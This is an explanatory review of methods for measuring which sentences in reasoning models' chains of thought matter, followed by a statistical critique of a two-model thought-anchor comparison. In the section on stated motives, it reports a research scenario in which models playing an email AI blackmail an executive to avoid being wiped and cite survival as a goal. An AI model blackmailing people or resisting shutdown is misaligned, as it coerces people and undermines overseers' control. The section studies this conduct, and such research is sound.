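$S_j$ counts as present wherever it appears in a rollout, so longer rollouts have more chances to contain a match. An expression of doubt that simply keeps the model writing would seem to cause every stock phrase about checking the work. Some of sentence 64's influence on the five later checks may come from this effect of length.

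### Receiver heads

A language model's attention heads move information between positions in a text. At each token, a head assigns a weight to every token so far, with the weights adding up to 1, and draws information from each token in proportion to its weight. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 48 layers of 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads. Bogdan and colleagues suspected that some of these heads concentrate on important sentences.

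For each head, they first average the weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences. This gives a matrix in which $A_{qk}$ is the average attention from sentence $q$ back to sentence $k$. They then average each column over sentences at least four places later, which gives every sentence a score $v_k$ for the attention it receives from a distance. A head that spreads its attention evenly produces similar scores for all sentences, while a selective head produces a few high peaks. Kurtosis measures how extreme the peaks are:

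$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\frac1n\sum_k (v_k-\bar v)^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_k (v_k-\bar v)^2\right)^2}$$

The kurtosis is about 18 if one of 20 sentences has a high score and the other 19 share the same low score, but it is 1 if ten share a high score and ten share a low one. The heads with the highest kurtosis, averaged over all traces, are the receiver heads, and the sentences that score high in these heads are "broadcasting" sentences.

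A head's kurtosis is fairly stable from problem to problem. When Bogdan and colleagues calculated it separately on two halves of the problems, the results correlated at $r=.67$. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to pick out the same sentences, with an average correlation of .60 between heads. Much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads, since randomly chosen heads correlated at .45.

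These heads attend most to plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks, and very little to calculations. This matches the ranking by counterfactual importance for plans and expressions of doubt, but not for self-checks, which had only a small effect on the answer.

A model can attend to a sentence without depending on it, so the researchers also disabled attention heads and measured accuracy on 32 MATH problems, with 16 attempts at each. As a control, they disabled the same number of other heads in the same layers. The intact model's accuracy was 64.1 percent.

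| Heads disabled | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads of either type made no significant difference. The gap between the two types is statistically significant at 512 heads ($p=.02$), but that is more than a quarter of the model's heads. The result suggests that receiver heads matter somewhat more than others, but does not show that they carry out a distinct part of the reasoning.

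A sentence's position also affects its score. Sentences late in a trace share a fixed total of attention with more earlier sentences, which lowers their scores. But the sentences that can attend to them are closer, and heads tend to give more weight to nearby text, which raises their scores. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why the two effects should cancel. They found no sign in exploratory checks that position invalidated their findings, and they corrected for it only by ignoring the nearest sentences.

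Evidence from other models is mixed. R1-Distill-Llama-8B also has heads that attend more to plans, doubts and self-checks, but they are not concentrated in its later layers as they are in the Qwen model. The sentences that received the most attention scored 1.8 times as high in the reasoning Qwen model as in a non-reasoning Qwen-14B that processed the same traces. The same comparison for Llama showed no difference. *Hiding in Plain Sight* uses receiver-head scores to find thought anchors in traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but it relies on the method without independently testing it.

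An informal blog post, *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026), looked for receiver heads in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a Google model without comparable reasoning training, using 100 GSM8K rollouts. It counted the top 1 percent of heads in each model as receiver heads, which made the proportions nearly equal by definition. Qwen's 12 heads were mostly in late layers and Gemma's three in early ones. Three heads are weak evidence about location, and the author acknowledges that the models differ in other training and that the traces were not matched for length. A single prominent sentence gives a kurtosis of about 18 in a trace of 20 sentences but about 98 in a trace of 100, so a model that writes longer traces can appear to have more selective heads.

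### Blocking attention to a sentence

In the third method, attention suppression, Bogdan and colleagues intervene directly by keeping the text of the trace fixed and preventing all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every head and layer. The network predicts each later token again. They compare the new prediction with the original one by KL divergence, take the logarithm, and average over the tokens of each later sentence. Repeating this for every sentence gives a matrix of links between sentences. This takes about one pass through the network per sentence, or roughly 144 for an average trace, while resampling takes 14,400 rollouts.

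Attention suppression and resampling measure different kinds of influence. Replacing step 2 of the baker's trace can change everything that follows, so resampling captures its total effect on step 5, including any effect that passes through steps 3 and 4. Suppression keeps the text of steps 3 and 4 fixed and tests whether the predictions in step 5 still depend on step 2. It aims to isolate this direct effect but does so imperfectly, because the network also processes steps 3 and 4 without access to step 2, and its internal representation of them may change even though their text does not.

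Models never encounter traces with hidden sentences in normal use, so suppressing a sentence may change a model's predictions simply because the input is unusual. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method. Suppression can also miss a sentence's influence when the trace states the same result more than once, because hiding one statement leaves the others visible.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete the sentence instead of masking it. They leave the remaining text unchanged and measure how much less probable each later sentence becomes. Their method fits a linear model to these measurements, but if they delete one sentence at a time and use no penalty term, each coefficient is simply a difference in average log probability per token:

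$$\beta_{i\to j}=\overline{\log p}\,(S_j\mid\text{all earlier text})-\overline{\log p}\,(S_j\mid\text{all earlier text except }S_i)$$

Researchers compared deleting sentences with suppressing attention to them, using five sets of questions and four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, including R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They judged each method by a perturbation curve, which tracks how the model's behaviour changes as more of the text the method identifies as important is altered. Deletion did better throughout, by up to 15 to 30 percent on GSM8K, depending on the model. If the test alters text by deleting it, as is common, it favours the deletion method. A trace with a sentence deleted is also unnatural, though probably less so than one with attention to a sentence suppressed.

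### One trace, three methods

Bogdan and colleagues apply all three methods to the trace about the base-16 number 66666. In this trace, the model first arrives at 20 bits (sentences 8 and 11), then proposes a check (sentence 12) and switches to the decimal conversion (sentence 13).

The share of rollouts that end in the correct answer, 19, declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12, and resampling puts the turning point at sentence 13. Sentence 13 should also be strongly linked to the sentences that carry out the conversion. For example, the formula in sentence 19 would be missing from any rollout in which the model writes the digits in binary instead.

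Receiver heads attend more to sentences that begin a calculation or state a conclusion, and this divides the trace into blocks. The model sets up the decimal conversion (sentences 13 to 19), calculates 419,430 (20 to 33), and works out the number of bits (34 to 41). It then finds that the result conflicts with its earlier answer (42 to 45) and repeats both calculations (46 to 62).

Attention suppression shows links between distant sentences. Hiding sentence 12 particularly affects sentence 43, which gives the new answer, and sentence 66, which suggests that leading zeros do not count. Hiding sentence 43 affects sentence 65, a question about why the answers differ. Hiding sentence 32, which gives the decimal result, affects sentences 46 and 59, where the verification of that result starts and ends. Bogdan and colleagues see a pattern of error, conflict and resolution in the first three links,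 and tentatively call it a circuit.

None of these five links starts at sentence 13, the most important sentence according to resampling. This makes sense if suppression measures direct effects. Once the model has written out the conversion, it can continue from the numbers and has little need to look back at the suggestion that led to them.

The interpretation as a circuit is less certain. The wrong answer appears in sentences 8 and 11, not in sentence 12, and this repetition may explain why hiding either sentence 8 or sentence 11 has less effect. Sentence 12 mentions leading zeros, so its link to sentence 66 may only reflect a repeated phrase. Sentence 66 also doesn't resolve the conflict, since the model returns to 20 bits two sentences later and sentence 71 contains the question of which answer is correct.

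### How well the methods agree

For a broader comparison, Bogdan and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations for each of the 20 traces. These correlations measure how similarly two methods rank the same items.

| Methods compared | Mean correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | .20 | .12 to .27 |
| Suppression and resampling, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | .34 | .27 to .40 |
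| Receiver heads and resampling | .22 | .17 to .30 |
| Receiver heads and suppression | .19 | .10 to .28 |

The first correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces and the third in 18, so the agreement is consistent, though it is also weak. A correlation of .20 means that one ranking accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in the other, and .34 means about 12 percent. The researchers still call the correlations between suppression and resampling substantial, because the two methods capture partly different effects and sampling noise in the rollouts limits how high any correlation can be. They attribute the higher figure among close neighbours to indirect effects having less room to build up over a short distance.

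Both arguments are reasonable, but some of the agreement may come from the distance between sentences. If two methods give higher scores to nearby sentences, their rankings will correlate even when they differ on which sentences matter at a given distance. The correlations therefore support the claim that the methods share some signal across a whole trace, but they don't justify much confidence in a link that only one method finds.

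The measured links may also differ from those a reader would draw. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines 14 types of connection between steps, such as a plan and the step that carries it out, or a claim and its correction. Pairs of annotators marked 31 traces independently and agreed closely on the connections (.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). Language models then annotated 1,260 more traces. The connections in the text did not match the causal dependencies that the researchers measured with Bogdan and colleagues' method. The measurements may be inaccurate, or the model that wrote the trace may rely on different sentences from those the written argument seems to depend on. Agreement among annotators cannot settle which is true, because it shows only that the text has a clear structure.

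### When a deleted idea comes back

Resampling removes a sentence from one place, but the model may write much the same thing a little later. In the baker's trace, 20 percent of rollouts still reach 16 after the slip in step 3, so they must contain the correction somewhere. The model may write "Wait, 3 × 12 is 36" two sentences later instead of in step 4. A comparison that replaces only step 4 counts such a rollout as one without the correction, and so underestimates what the correction contributes.

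Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how persistently an idea returns. They call this resilience, and calculate it as follows:

1. Resample the trace from the position of the target sentence.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the target.
3. If it is similar enough, add one to the count, move to that sentence, and resample from there.
4. Stop when no similar sentence appears, or after a fixed maximum number of rounds.

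They then compare answers using only rollouts from which the idea has disappeared completely. If $T_j$ is the sentence at position $j$ of such a rollout, the resulting measure, "counterfactual++ importance", is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\text{ for all }j\ge i)\,\|\,p(A)\,\big].$$

This measure differs from counterfactual importance only in applying the condition to the whole rest of the trace. For the correction in step 4, the share of remaining rollouts that end in 16 would fall from 20 percent to nearly zero, so the importance of the correction would rise.

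This stricter condition has a drawback, because it selects rollouts by what happens after the sentence. A rollout may lack an idea because the removal succeeded, or because the model had already taken a different course for some other reason. In the baker's trace, choosing rollouts without the correction mostly selects those with the wrong answer. The more closely a sentence's content is tied to the outcome, the more of its measured importance comes from this selection.

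### Stated motives for blackmail

Macar and colleagues used the measure to test whether the reasons models give for an action influence that action. Their scenario comes from a study of "agentic misalignment" by Aengus Lynch and co-workers. A model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. The emails show that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at five o'clock, and that he is having an affair. Some models send an email threatening to expose him, and their traces often contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

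The experiment covered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model, the researchers took 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model sorted the responses into six categories, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Statements about self-preservation were the least resilient type of sentence in all four models, and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were two outcomes, each with a probability near 50 percent, this would correspond to a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to tell Kyle that the affair will come out, had clearly higher counterfactual++ importance. Ordinary counterfactual importance had differed little between the types.

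The low score for self-preservation is the more convincing result. It was low even though the labelling instructions put plans that emphasised survival in that category, which should have raised the score. The selection problem is serious for plans. A rollout that never contains anything like a plan to threaten Kyle is unlikely to end in blackmail, so the measure would give such plans a high score almost automatically.

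The self-preservation experiment shows that stating the motive adds little, but the threat of shutdown could still influence the model through the prompt. The prompt includes an instruction to consider what the situation implies for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, and several emails announce the wipe. These remain when a sentence about survival disappears from the trace. Macar and colleagues suggest that such sentences work more as rationalisations than as causes, but they call the result a null finding and say that it does not settle whether self-preservation is at work in the models.

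### Text the model would not have written

Many earlier experiments changed traces by hand or inserted text from another source. Such text is off-policy, because the model would probably not have written it at that point. Macar and colleagues compared off-policy and on-policy insertions in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences that might discourage the behaviour, such as ones that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from another model's traces or a different trace by the same model. The researchers obtained on-policy sentences by sampling many continuations at the chosen point and keeping those with the intended meaning.

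Off-policy sentences mostly had near-zero effects on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. On-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar when the researchers chose positions at random rather than using the most influential ones. Off-policy sentences were still less effective when an AI agent wrote them with access to the model's token probabilities.

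The researchers also examined the text immediately around each insertion to see whether the model ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan.

| Scenario | Handwritten: ignored | Handwritten: plan changed | On-policy: ignored | On-policy: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5% | 64.7% | 11.4% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0% | 78.5% | 7.1% | 87.4% |
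| MATH problems | 9.2% | 64.7% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the two kinds of sentence changed the immediate plan about equally often, so most of the difference in final outcomes must arise later. The model may try another approach after a handwritten sentence and then return to its original plan.

The examples in *Thought Branches* suggest that on-policy sentences may also work better than handwritten ones because they are more relevant, apart from any difference in how naturally they read. After one handwritten insertion, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", the model goes on discussing Kyle's keycard. An on-policy insertion, "However, that's speculative", follows a guess that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the model drops the idea. This insertion is a specific and fair objection to the guess.

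A small effect is hard to interpret in older editing studies. When Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into a step and the answer stayed the same, the step may have been irrelevant, or the model may have ignored or repaired text that did not fit. The same problem affects *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), which slightly changes the numbers in a step and calls the step "decorative" if the answer barely changes. A model can often recalculate the correct number from the question. The study also runs comparisons that alter all the preceding steps, which makes recalculation harder but leaves the question intact.

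The objection is weaker for mathematics, the subject of most step-level research. On the MATH problems, the model ignored on-policy sentences more than three times as often as handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. However, on-policy sentences changed the text slightly more by another of their measures, scoring 3.84 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5.

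### How small models react to foreign text

Inserting unrelated reasoning into a model's trace can also make it fail a problem it would otherwise have solved. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) tested this on 15 open models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They took problems that a model could solve, cut its trace at one of five points, and inserted the opening fifth of a trace that the same model had written for a different problem. They let the model continue and checked whether it still reached the right answer.

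On mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the average success rate after the insertion was 74.9 percent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered in 60.6 percent of cases, while Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest Qwen3 model in the test, recovered in 98.4 percent. General ability does not explain such differences, since AM-Thinking-32B, the strongest of the 15 models on the mathematics benchmarks, recovered in only 33.4 percent.

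Insertions at the very start of a trace did the most damage. Keeping only the original first paragraph, which usually restates the question, raised the average recovery rate above 83.5 percent for all but two models. A restatement like step 1 of the baker's trace may help a model recover from an interruption even if it has no measurable effect under normal conditions.

Training affects how well a model recovers. Li and Goyal trained small Qwen2.5 models on correct traces from three different teachers. The models that learned from AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than the others, although their benchmark scores were similar. Reinforcement learning then closed the gap in recovery. Two of the 15 models, DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B, are versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with additional reinforcement learning. They recovered in 82.4 and 88.0 percent of cases, respectively.

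These results make it harder to compare small DeepSeek and Qwen models using edited traces. The DeepSeek model's answers might change more often because it is less reliable on unfamiliar text, even if the edited steps were equally important to both models. Resampling avoids this problem if the same model writes both the steps and the rollouts.

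## The comparison of two small models: consistent or exploratory?

Asankhaya Sharma, who develops the open-source tool Pivotal Token Search (PTS), published *Understanding Model Reasoning Through Thought Anchors* in July 2025 as a community article on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The two models it compares are an obvious pairing, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* also compares them directly. Sharma announced the results under the username codelion and wrote that they reveal "different cognitive architectures rather than simple performance differences".

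Sharma used PTS to find thought anchors in both models' traces on the same part of GSM8K. Each anchor has a score, prob_delta, that measures how much the step changes the probability of a correct answer.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with anchors | 56 | 32 |
| Anchors | 148 | 110 |
| Average prob_delta | 0.278 | 0.408 |
| Anchors with a positive effect | 71.6% | 82.7% |
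| "Risk-adjusted quality score" | 0.466 | 0.845 |
| Failure labels | 32 logical errors, 6 computational mistakes, 4 missing steps | 19 logical errors |
| Average sentence length | 58.0 characters | 47.7 characters |

Sharma reads the higher average as a sign that the DeepSeek model concentrates its effort in a few high-impact steps, while Qwen3-0.6B spreads it over many. Sharma calls the DeepSeek model "consistent" because it has a higher positive share and only one failure type, and the Qwen model "exploratory" because its effects vary more and it fails in more ways. Sharma considers neither style better in general.

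The article lists four limitations: it uses few anchors, covers only mathematics, compares two small models, and tracks nothing over time. It also mentions that the DeepSeek model is larger and distilled from a reasoning model, and it leaves tests of causal relationships to future work. None of these caveats addresses whether a strategy can be inferred from the scores.

### Ten rollouts and a threshold

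The reliability of each score depends on how many rollouts were used to estimate it. The article prints the commands that produced the data, but they don't set the number of rollouts or the effect size that qualifies a sentence as an anchor, so PTS would have used its defaults. Sharma, writing as codelion (2025), listed these in *Pivotal Token Search* in May 2025 as ten rollouts, a threshold of 0.2 and a temperature of 0.6. That documentation predates the anchor feature, so the defaults may have changed by July, but no better figures are available.

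With ten rollouts on each side, a step that has no effect appears to reach the threshold about half the time when the true chance of success is 0.5, but only about 24 percent of the time when it is 0.9 and 11 percent when it is 0.95. Models with moderate chances of success therefore have the most false anchors.

About half of false anchors are positive and half negative, because chance is as likely to lower the estimate before a step as the one after it. False anchors therefore move the positive share towards 50 percent and the signed average towards zero, and Qwen3-0.6B is closer to both values than the other model. A less accurate model could look more "exploratory" in this analysis because more of its anchors are false.

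It is hard to tell how much noise the data contain, but the number of anchors suggests less than the defaults alone would imply. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), a study of when reasoning models can skip their trace, reports that the smallest distilled DeepSeek model it tested, evidently the 1.5B one, averages 2,455 tokens on GSM8K. That is roughly 84 sentences at the tokens-per-sentence ratio that Bogdan and colleagues found for a larger model. If PTS had tested every sentence with ten rollouts, an error rate of 11 percent would have produced about nine false anchors per trace, but Sharma reports only 3.4 anchors per problem. Either the values were mostly very close to 0 or 1, or PTS tested only some of the sentences, used more rollouts or capped the number of anchors. For tokens, at least, *Introducing Pivotal Token Search (PTS)* describes a binary search like the one in the *Phi-4 Technical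 Report*, which skips stretches with little net change.

The individual examples also raise doubts. Sharma picks out four sentences as most influential, two with an effect of +1 and two with an effect of −1. An effect of +1 means that every rollout with the sentence succeeded and every rollout without it failed, and −1 means the reverse. One of the +1 examples is the Qwen model's opening, "First, we need to figure out the number of flowers in each color". If its true effect were +1, every other sentence the model might have written there would lead to a wrong answer, which is hard to believe of such an ordinary plan. Chance probably exaggerated a smaller effect, as it tends to when someone selects the most extreme of many noisy estimates.

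One negative example from the DeepSeek model is the sentence "Adding 25 and 50 gives 75". It is labeled "logical error", and Sharma attributes the failure to incorrect arithmetic, but the sum is correct. The model may have gone on to give 75 as its final answer, or the comparison itself may have gone wrong. Sharma explains only that PTS compares success with and without a sentence, not whether it deletes the sentence or resamples it.

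### One difference counted twice

Sharma presents the average effect and the positive share as separate findings. They may not be separate, depending on whether the averages keep the sign of each effect, which the article does not specify. Individual scores are signed, since the examples include values of −1.

Suppose the averages are signed too, and that positive and negative anchors have the same average size, $m$. For the Qwen model and the DeepSeek model respectively,

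$$0.716\,m-0.284\,m=0.278 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.827\,m-0.173\,m=0.408.$$

The first equation gives $m\approx0.64$ and the second $m\approx0.62$. On these assumptions, a typical anchor has almost the same impact in both models. The averages differ only because more of the DeepSeek model's anchors are positive, so there is no separate evidence for the claim that its steps have a higher impact.

The "risk-adjusted" scores support the same conclusion, although the article gives no formula for them. A common risk-adjusted measure in finance is the Sharpe ratio, which in its simplest form is an average return divided by its standard deviation. If Sharma calculated the scores this way from the effects, the standard deviations must be $0.278/0.466\approx0.60$ for Qwen3-0.6B and $0.408/0.845\approx0.48$ for the DeepSeek model. Unsigned effects lie between 0 and 1, so with an average of 0.278 their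 standard deviation could be at most about 0.45, which is less than 0.60. The averages would therefore have to be signed. The root mean square, another measure of typical size, follows from the average and standard deviation, and would be 0.66 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.63 for the DeepSeek model.

Alternatively, the averages may ignore the signs. Sharma's description makes this less likely, since it attributes more extreme values in both directions to Qwen3-0.6B, which would be odd if its anchors were much smaller on average. With ten rollouts, a threshold of 0.2 and a true value of 0.5, false anchors have an average size of about 0.29. If 0.278 were an unsigned average, the Qwen model's anchors would therefore be no larger than those that chance produces. They could not all be noise, because 71.6 percent are positive, but we could infer little about how the model reasons from their average size.

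In either case, Sharma's two averages must reflect which problems, traces or sentences PTS kept, so they are not neutral summaries of the models' traces. The signed effects of all steps in a large, unselected sample average zero for any model, but both of these averages are well above zero. The article does not explain whether PTS kept correct traces, incorrect ones or both.

### Fewer steps or more?

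The DeepSeek model averages 3.4 anchors per problem and Qwen3-0.6B averages 2.6, so by this count the supposedly concentrated model has more influential steps than the supposedly distributed one. The claim that the DeepSeek model uses "fewer" influential steps seems to rest on its lower total of 110 anchors, which come from only 32 problems.

Anchors per problem may not be the right count either. In one complete trace, the signed effects of all steps add up to at most 1, but if the averages are signed, the DeepSeek model's anchors add up to $110\times0.408/32\approx1.40$ per problem. Smaller steps could cancel the excess, but it seems more likely that PTS drew several traces for some problems, or that prob_delta is not the difference between successive values. The article mentions diverse traces per problem for the Qwen model, which also suggests several traces. A fair comparison would need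 the number of anchors per trace and the total number of sentences, and the article reports neither.

Du and colleagues distinguish concentrated from distributed reasoning more directly. In incorrect responses, they tracked the probability of the wrong answer that the model eventually gave, from the start of the response to the end. They called the rise in this probability a "sudden climb" if a single step accounted for at least half of it, and a "gradual climb" otherwise. For Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, writing ordinary chains of thought with thinking mode off, the probability climbed suddenly in 48 to 56 percent of cases and gradually in 39 to 46 percent. With thinking mode on, it climbed suddenly in 24 percent of cases and gradually in 59 percent for the 1.7B model.

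The same network can therefore look concentrated or distributed depending on which mode it runs in. The thinking traces came from only three of the six sets of problems, and the researchers left out traces longer than 600 steps, so part of the difference may come from this selection. Still, the result makes it risky to treat either pattern as a fixed property of a model. A longer trace has more places where a change can occur, so the contrast between Sharma's two models might disappear if their traces were equally long.

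Sentence length, by contrast, supports Sharma's case, since the DeepSeek model's shorter sentences should make its individual effects smaller. Sharma also claims that longer sentences mean the Qwen model "processes information in larger, more integrated chunks", but there is little support for this. A sentence ends where the model writes a full stop, and the network does the same amount of computation for each token before and after it.

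### Could the difference be chance?

The positive shares correspond to 106 of 148 anchors for Qwen3-0.6B and 91 of 110 for the DeepSeek model. If every anchor were an independent observation, the standard test for two proportions would apply. Here $\hat p$ is the positive share in the pooled data, 197 of 258:

$$z=\frac{0.827-0.716}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\tfrac1{148}+\tfrac1{110}\right)}}\approx2.1$$

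A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time, which just meets the usual 5 percent standard.

However, anchors from the same problem are unlikely to be independent. If a problem is easy for a model to set up but hard to finish, the model's anchors for that problem will tend to be similar. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect, $1+(n-1)\rho$, where $n$ is the number of observations per group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. If $\rho=0.3$, the design effect is about 1.5 for Qwen3-0.6B and 1.7 for the DeepSeek model, so their anchors carry as much information as roughly 99 and 64 independent ones. The value of $z$ drops to about 1.6, and chance would produce a difference this large about 10 percent of the time.

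The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. The true figure could be higher or lower, and could even be negative, because a slip and its correction in the same trace have opposite signs. But a result that is significant at the 5 percent level only when anchors are treated as independent is weak support for a claim about cognitive architecture. The difference between the average effects is no stronger as evidence. Using the standard deviations inferred from the risk-adjusted scores, its test statistic is about 1.9 if the anchors are independent and 1.5 with the same correction.

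The failure types cannot support much of an argument about complex and simple ways of failing, because the article does not describe how PTS assigns the labels and one category includes a correct sum. The label totals, 42 and 19, exactly match the numbers of negative anchors, so the labels describe those same anchors and are not separate observations of failed solutions. Ten of Qwen3-0.6B's 42 labels are something other than "logical error", compared with none of the DeepSeek model's 19. If those ten labels had fallen at random among all 61 negative anchors, they would all have landed on the Qwen model only about 1.6 percent of the time. Sample size alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, although the calculation again treats the anchors as independent.

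Sharma also gives only one pair of commands and one set of results, and another run might look different. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for the stability of reasoning, repeats each evaluation 30 times and finds that models' results overlap so much that comparing one run of each can reverse their ranking. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports 64 runs of the AIME 2024 problems on several models, and the best and worst runs of DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, differed by more than 20 percentage points. That set has only 30 problems, so 20 points is six problems, about the difference one would expect with the 32 problems behind the DeepSeek anchors.

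### Accuracy as a rival explanation

Sharma argues that using an identical procedure for both models "ensures that observed differences reflect genuine model characteristics rather than experimental artifacts". Identical settings rule out some artifacts, such as those caused by different temperatures, but they don't make the measurement equally accurate for both models, because the effect of noise and the room for improvement both depend on how often a model succeeds.

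The two models probably differ a lot in accuracy. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-0.6B answered 62.7 percent of 989 GSM8K problems correctly. The smallest distilled DeepSeek model in *The Zero-Step Thinking* reached 85.7 percent with a reasoning trace and 72.7 percent without one. The studies used different prompts and sampling methods, so the true gap may be smaller than 23 points.

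Higher accuracy would explain why the DeepSeek model has anchors on fewer problems. When its probability of success is near 1 at the start of a trace, no step can raise it by 0.2, and few are likely to lower it that much. Du and colleagues found this pattern across six sets of mathematics problems. Responses to GSM8K and MATH500 contained consequential steps least often, while those to the harder AIME problems almost always contained at least one. They also found that larger Qwen3 models do better mainly because the correct answer is already likely before the first step. The correct answer stayed likely from start to finish in 25 percent of responses from the smallest of the three models and 39 percent from the largest. For the 1.7B model, turning on thinking mode raised this share from 24 to 61 percent.

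Because of this filter, the two sets of anchors come from different problems. At least 24 of Qwen3-0.6B's 56 problems produced no anchors for the DeepSeek model, and the article does not report how many problems the two sets share. The DeepSeek anchors presumably come from problems that are hard for that model, while Qwen3-0.6B's problems include many that the DeepSeek model solves easily. Differences in the problems may also explain the models' "reasoning personalities", Sharma's term for clusters in a plot of sentence embeddings. Sentences about flower gardens and sentences about care packages would form separate clusters even if one model had written them all.

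Accuracy could also account for the difference in positive shares. Imagine that in both models, 90 percent of anchors in correct traces are positive and 40 percent of those in incorrect traces. If PTS kept one trace per problem regardless of whether it was correct, and the proportion of correct traces matched the benchmark scores, the positive share would be

$$0.627\times0.9+0.373\times0.4\approx0.71$$

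for Qwen3-0.6B and

$$0.857\times0.9+0.143\times0.4\approx0.83$$

for the DeepSeek model. These are almost exactly Sharma's figures. The 90 and 40 percent are invented, and were chosen to fit, so the calculation is no evidence that this is what happened. It does show that the published shares are compatible with two models whose steps behave identically once we know whether a trace is correct.

Accuracy explains some of the results better than others. If PTS kept only correct traces, the more accurate model would have less room for improvement, so its average effect should be lower, not higher. Other differences between the models could then explain the higher effect, including size, base model, teacher and method of distillation.

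### Measuring consistency directly

"Consistent" usually means that a model does much the same thing each time it faces the same task. The positive share of anchors does not measure this. A model could have only helpful anchors and still answer differently every time, or it could make the same mistake in every trace and have many harmful anchors.

The simplest direct measure is the mode share, the proportion of samples that end in the most common answer. Another is the entropy of the answers,

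$$H=-\sum_a p_a\log p_a,$$

where $p_a$ is the proportion of samples that end in answer $a$. It is zero if every sample gives the same answer and grows as the answers spread out. Suppose one model gives 16 for the baker's problem in 60 percent of samples and 12 in the rest. A second model also gives 16 in 60 percent, but spreads the remaining 40 percent evenly over eight wrong answers. Both have a mode share of 60 percent and the same accuracy. The entropy is 0.67 for the first model and 1.50 for the second, which has no habitual mistake.

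Faghih and colleagues measured how consistent models are when the wording of a question changes. They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase each question, filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning, and tested 13 models. They used deterministic decoding, so the variation came from the wording, not random sampling. Across all models and four sets of questions, average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but up to 47 percent of the questions received conflicting results under different wordings. For Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, accuracy averaged 58.3 percent across wordings, about 4 points less than on the original questions, and on average 84 percent of the wordings of a question led to the same result. This is direct evidence about the consistency of one of Sharma's models, but the study did not include the DeepSeek model, so it can't be used to compare the two.

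In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models with 2 to 8 billion parameters each multiple-choice question ten times. At low temperatures, the models typically answered between 50 and 80 percent of the questions consistently. Models with 50 to 80 billion parameters seemed much more consistent. If the trend extends to smaller models, we should expect a 1.5B model to be more consistent than a 0.6B one, whatever their strategies.

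Accuracy also sets a minimum for consistency. The most common answer to a problem is at least as common as the correct one, so a model's average mode share cannot be lower than its accuracy. The DeepSeek model is 85.7 percent accurate, so its average mode share under the same conditions must be at least 85.7 percent. Finding that it is more consistent than Qwen3-0.6B would therefore add little to finding that it is more accurate. Evidence for a consistent style would have to come from problems that the two models solve equally often, or from the spread of their wrong answers.

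### Attempts that find different solutions

A model can explore between traces, by taking different routes on repeated attempts at a problem, or within a single trace, by trying one approach and then another. The two need separate measures, because a model might try many approaches within each trace and still reach the same answer every time.

Researchers often measure exploration between traces with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If each sample succeeds with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$ for a single problem. Models with the same pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, can differ in pass@k. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. With ten attempts, the first still solves 50 percent of the problems, but the second solves 99.9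 percent. It would be fair to call the first consistent and the second exploratory, at least as a description of their results.

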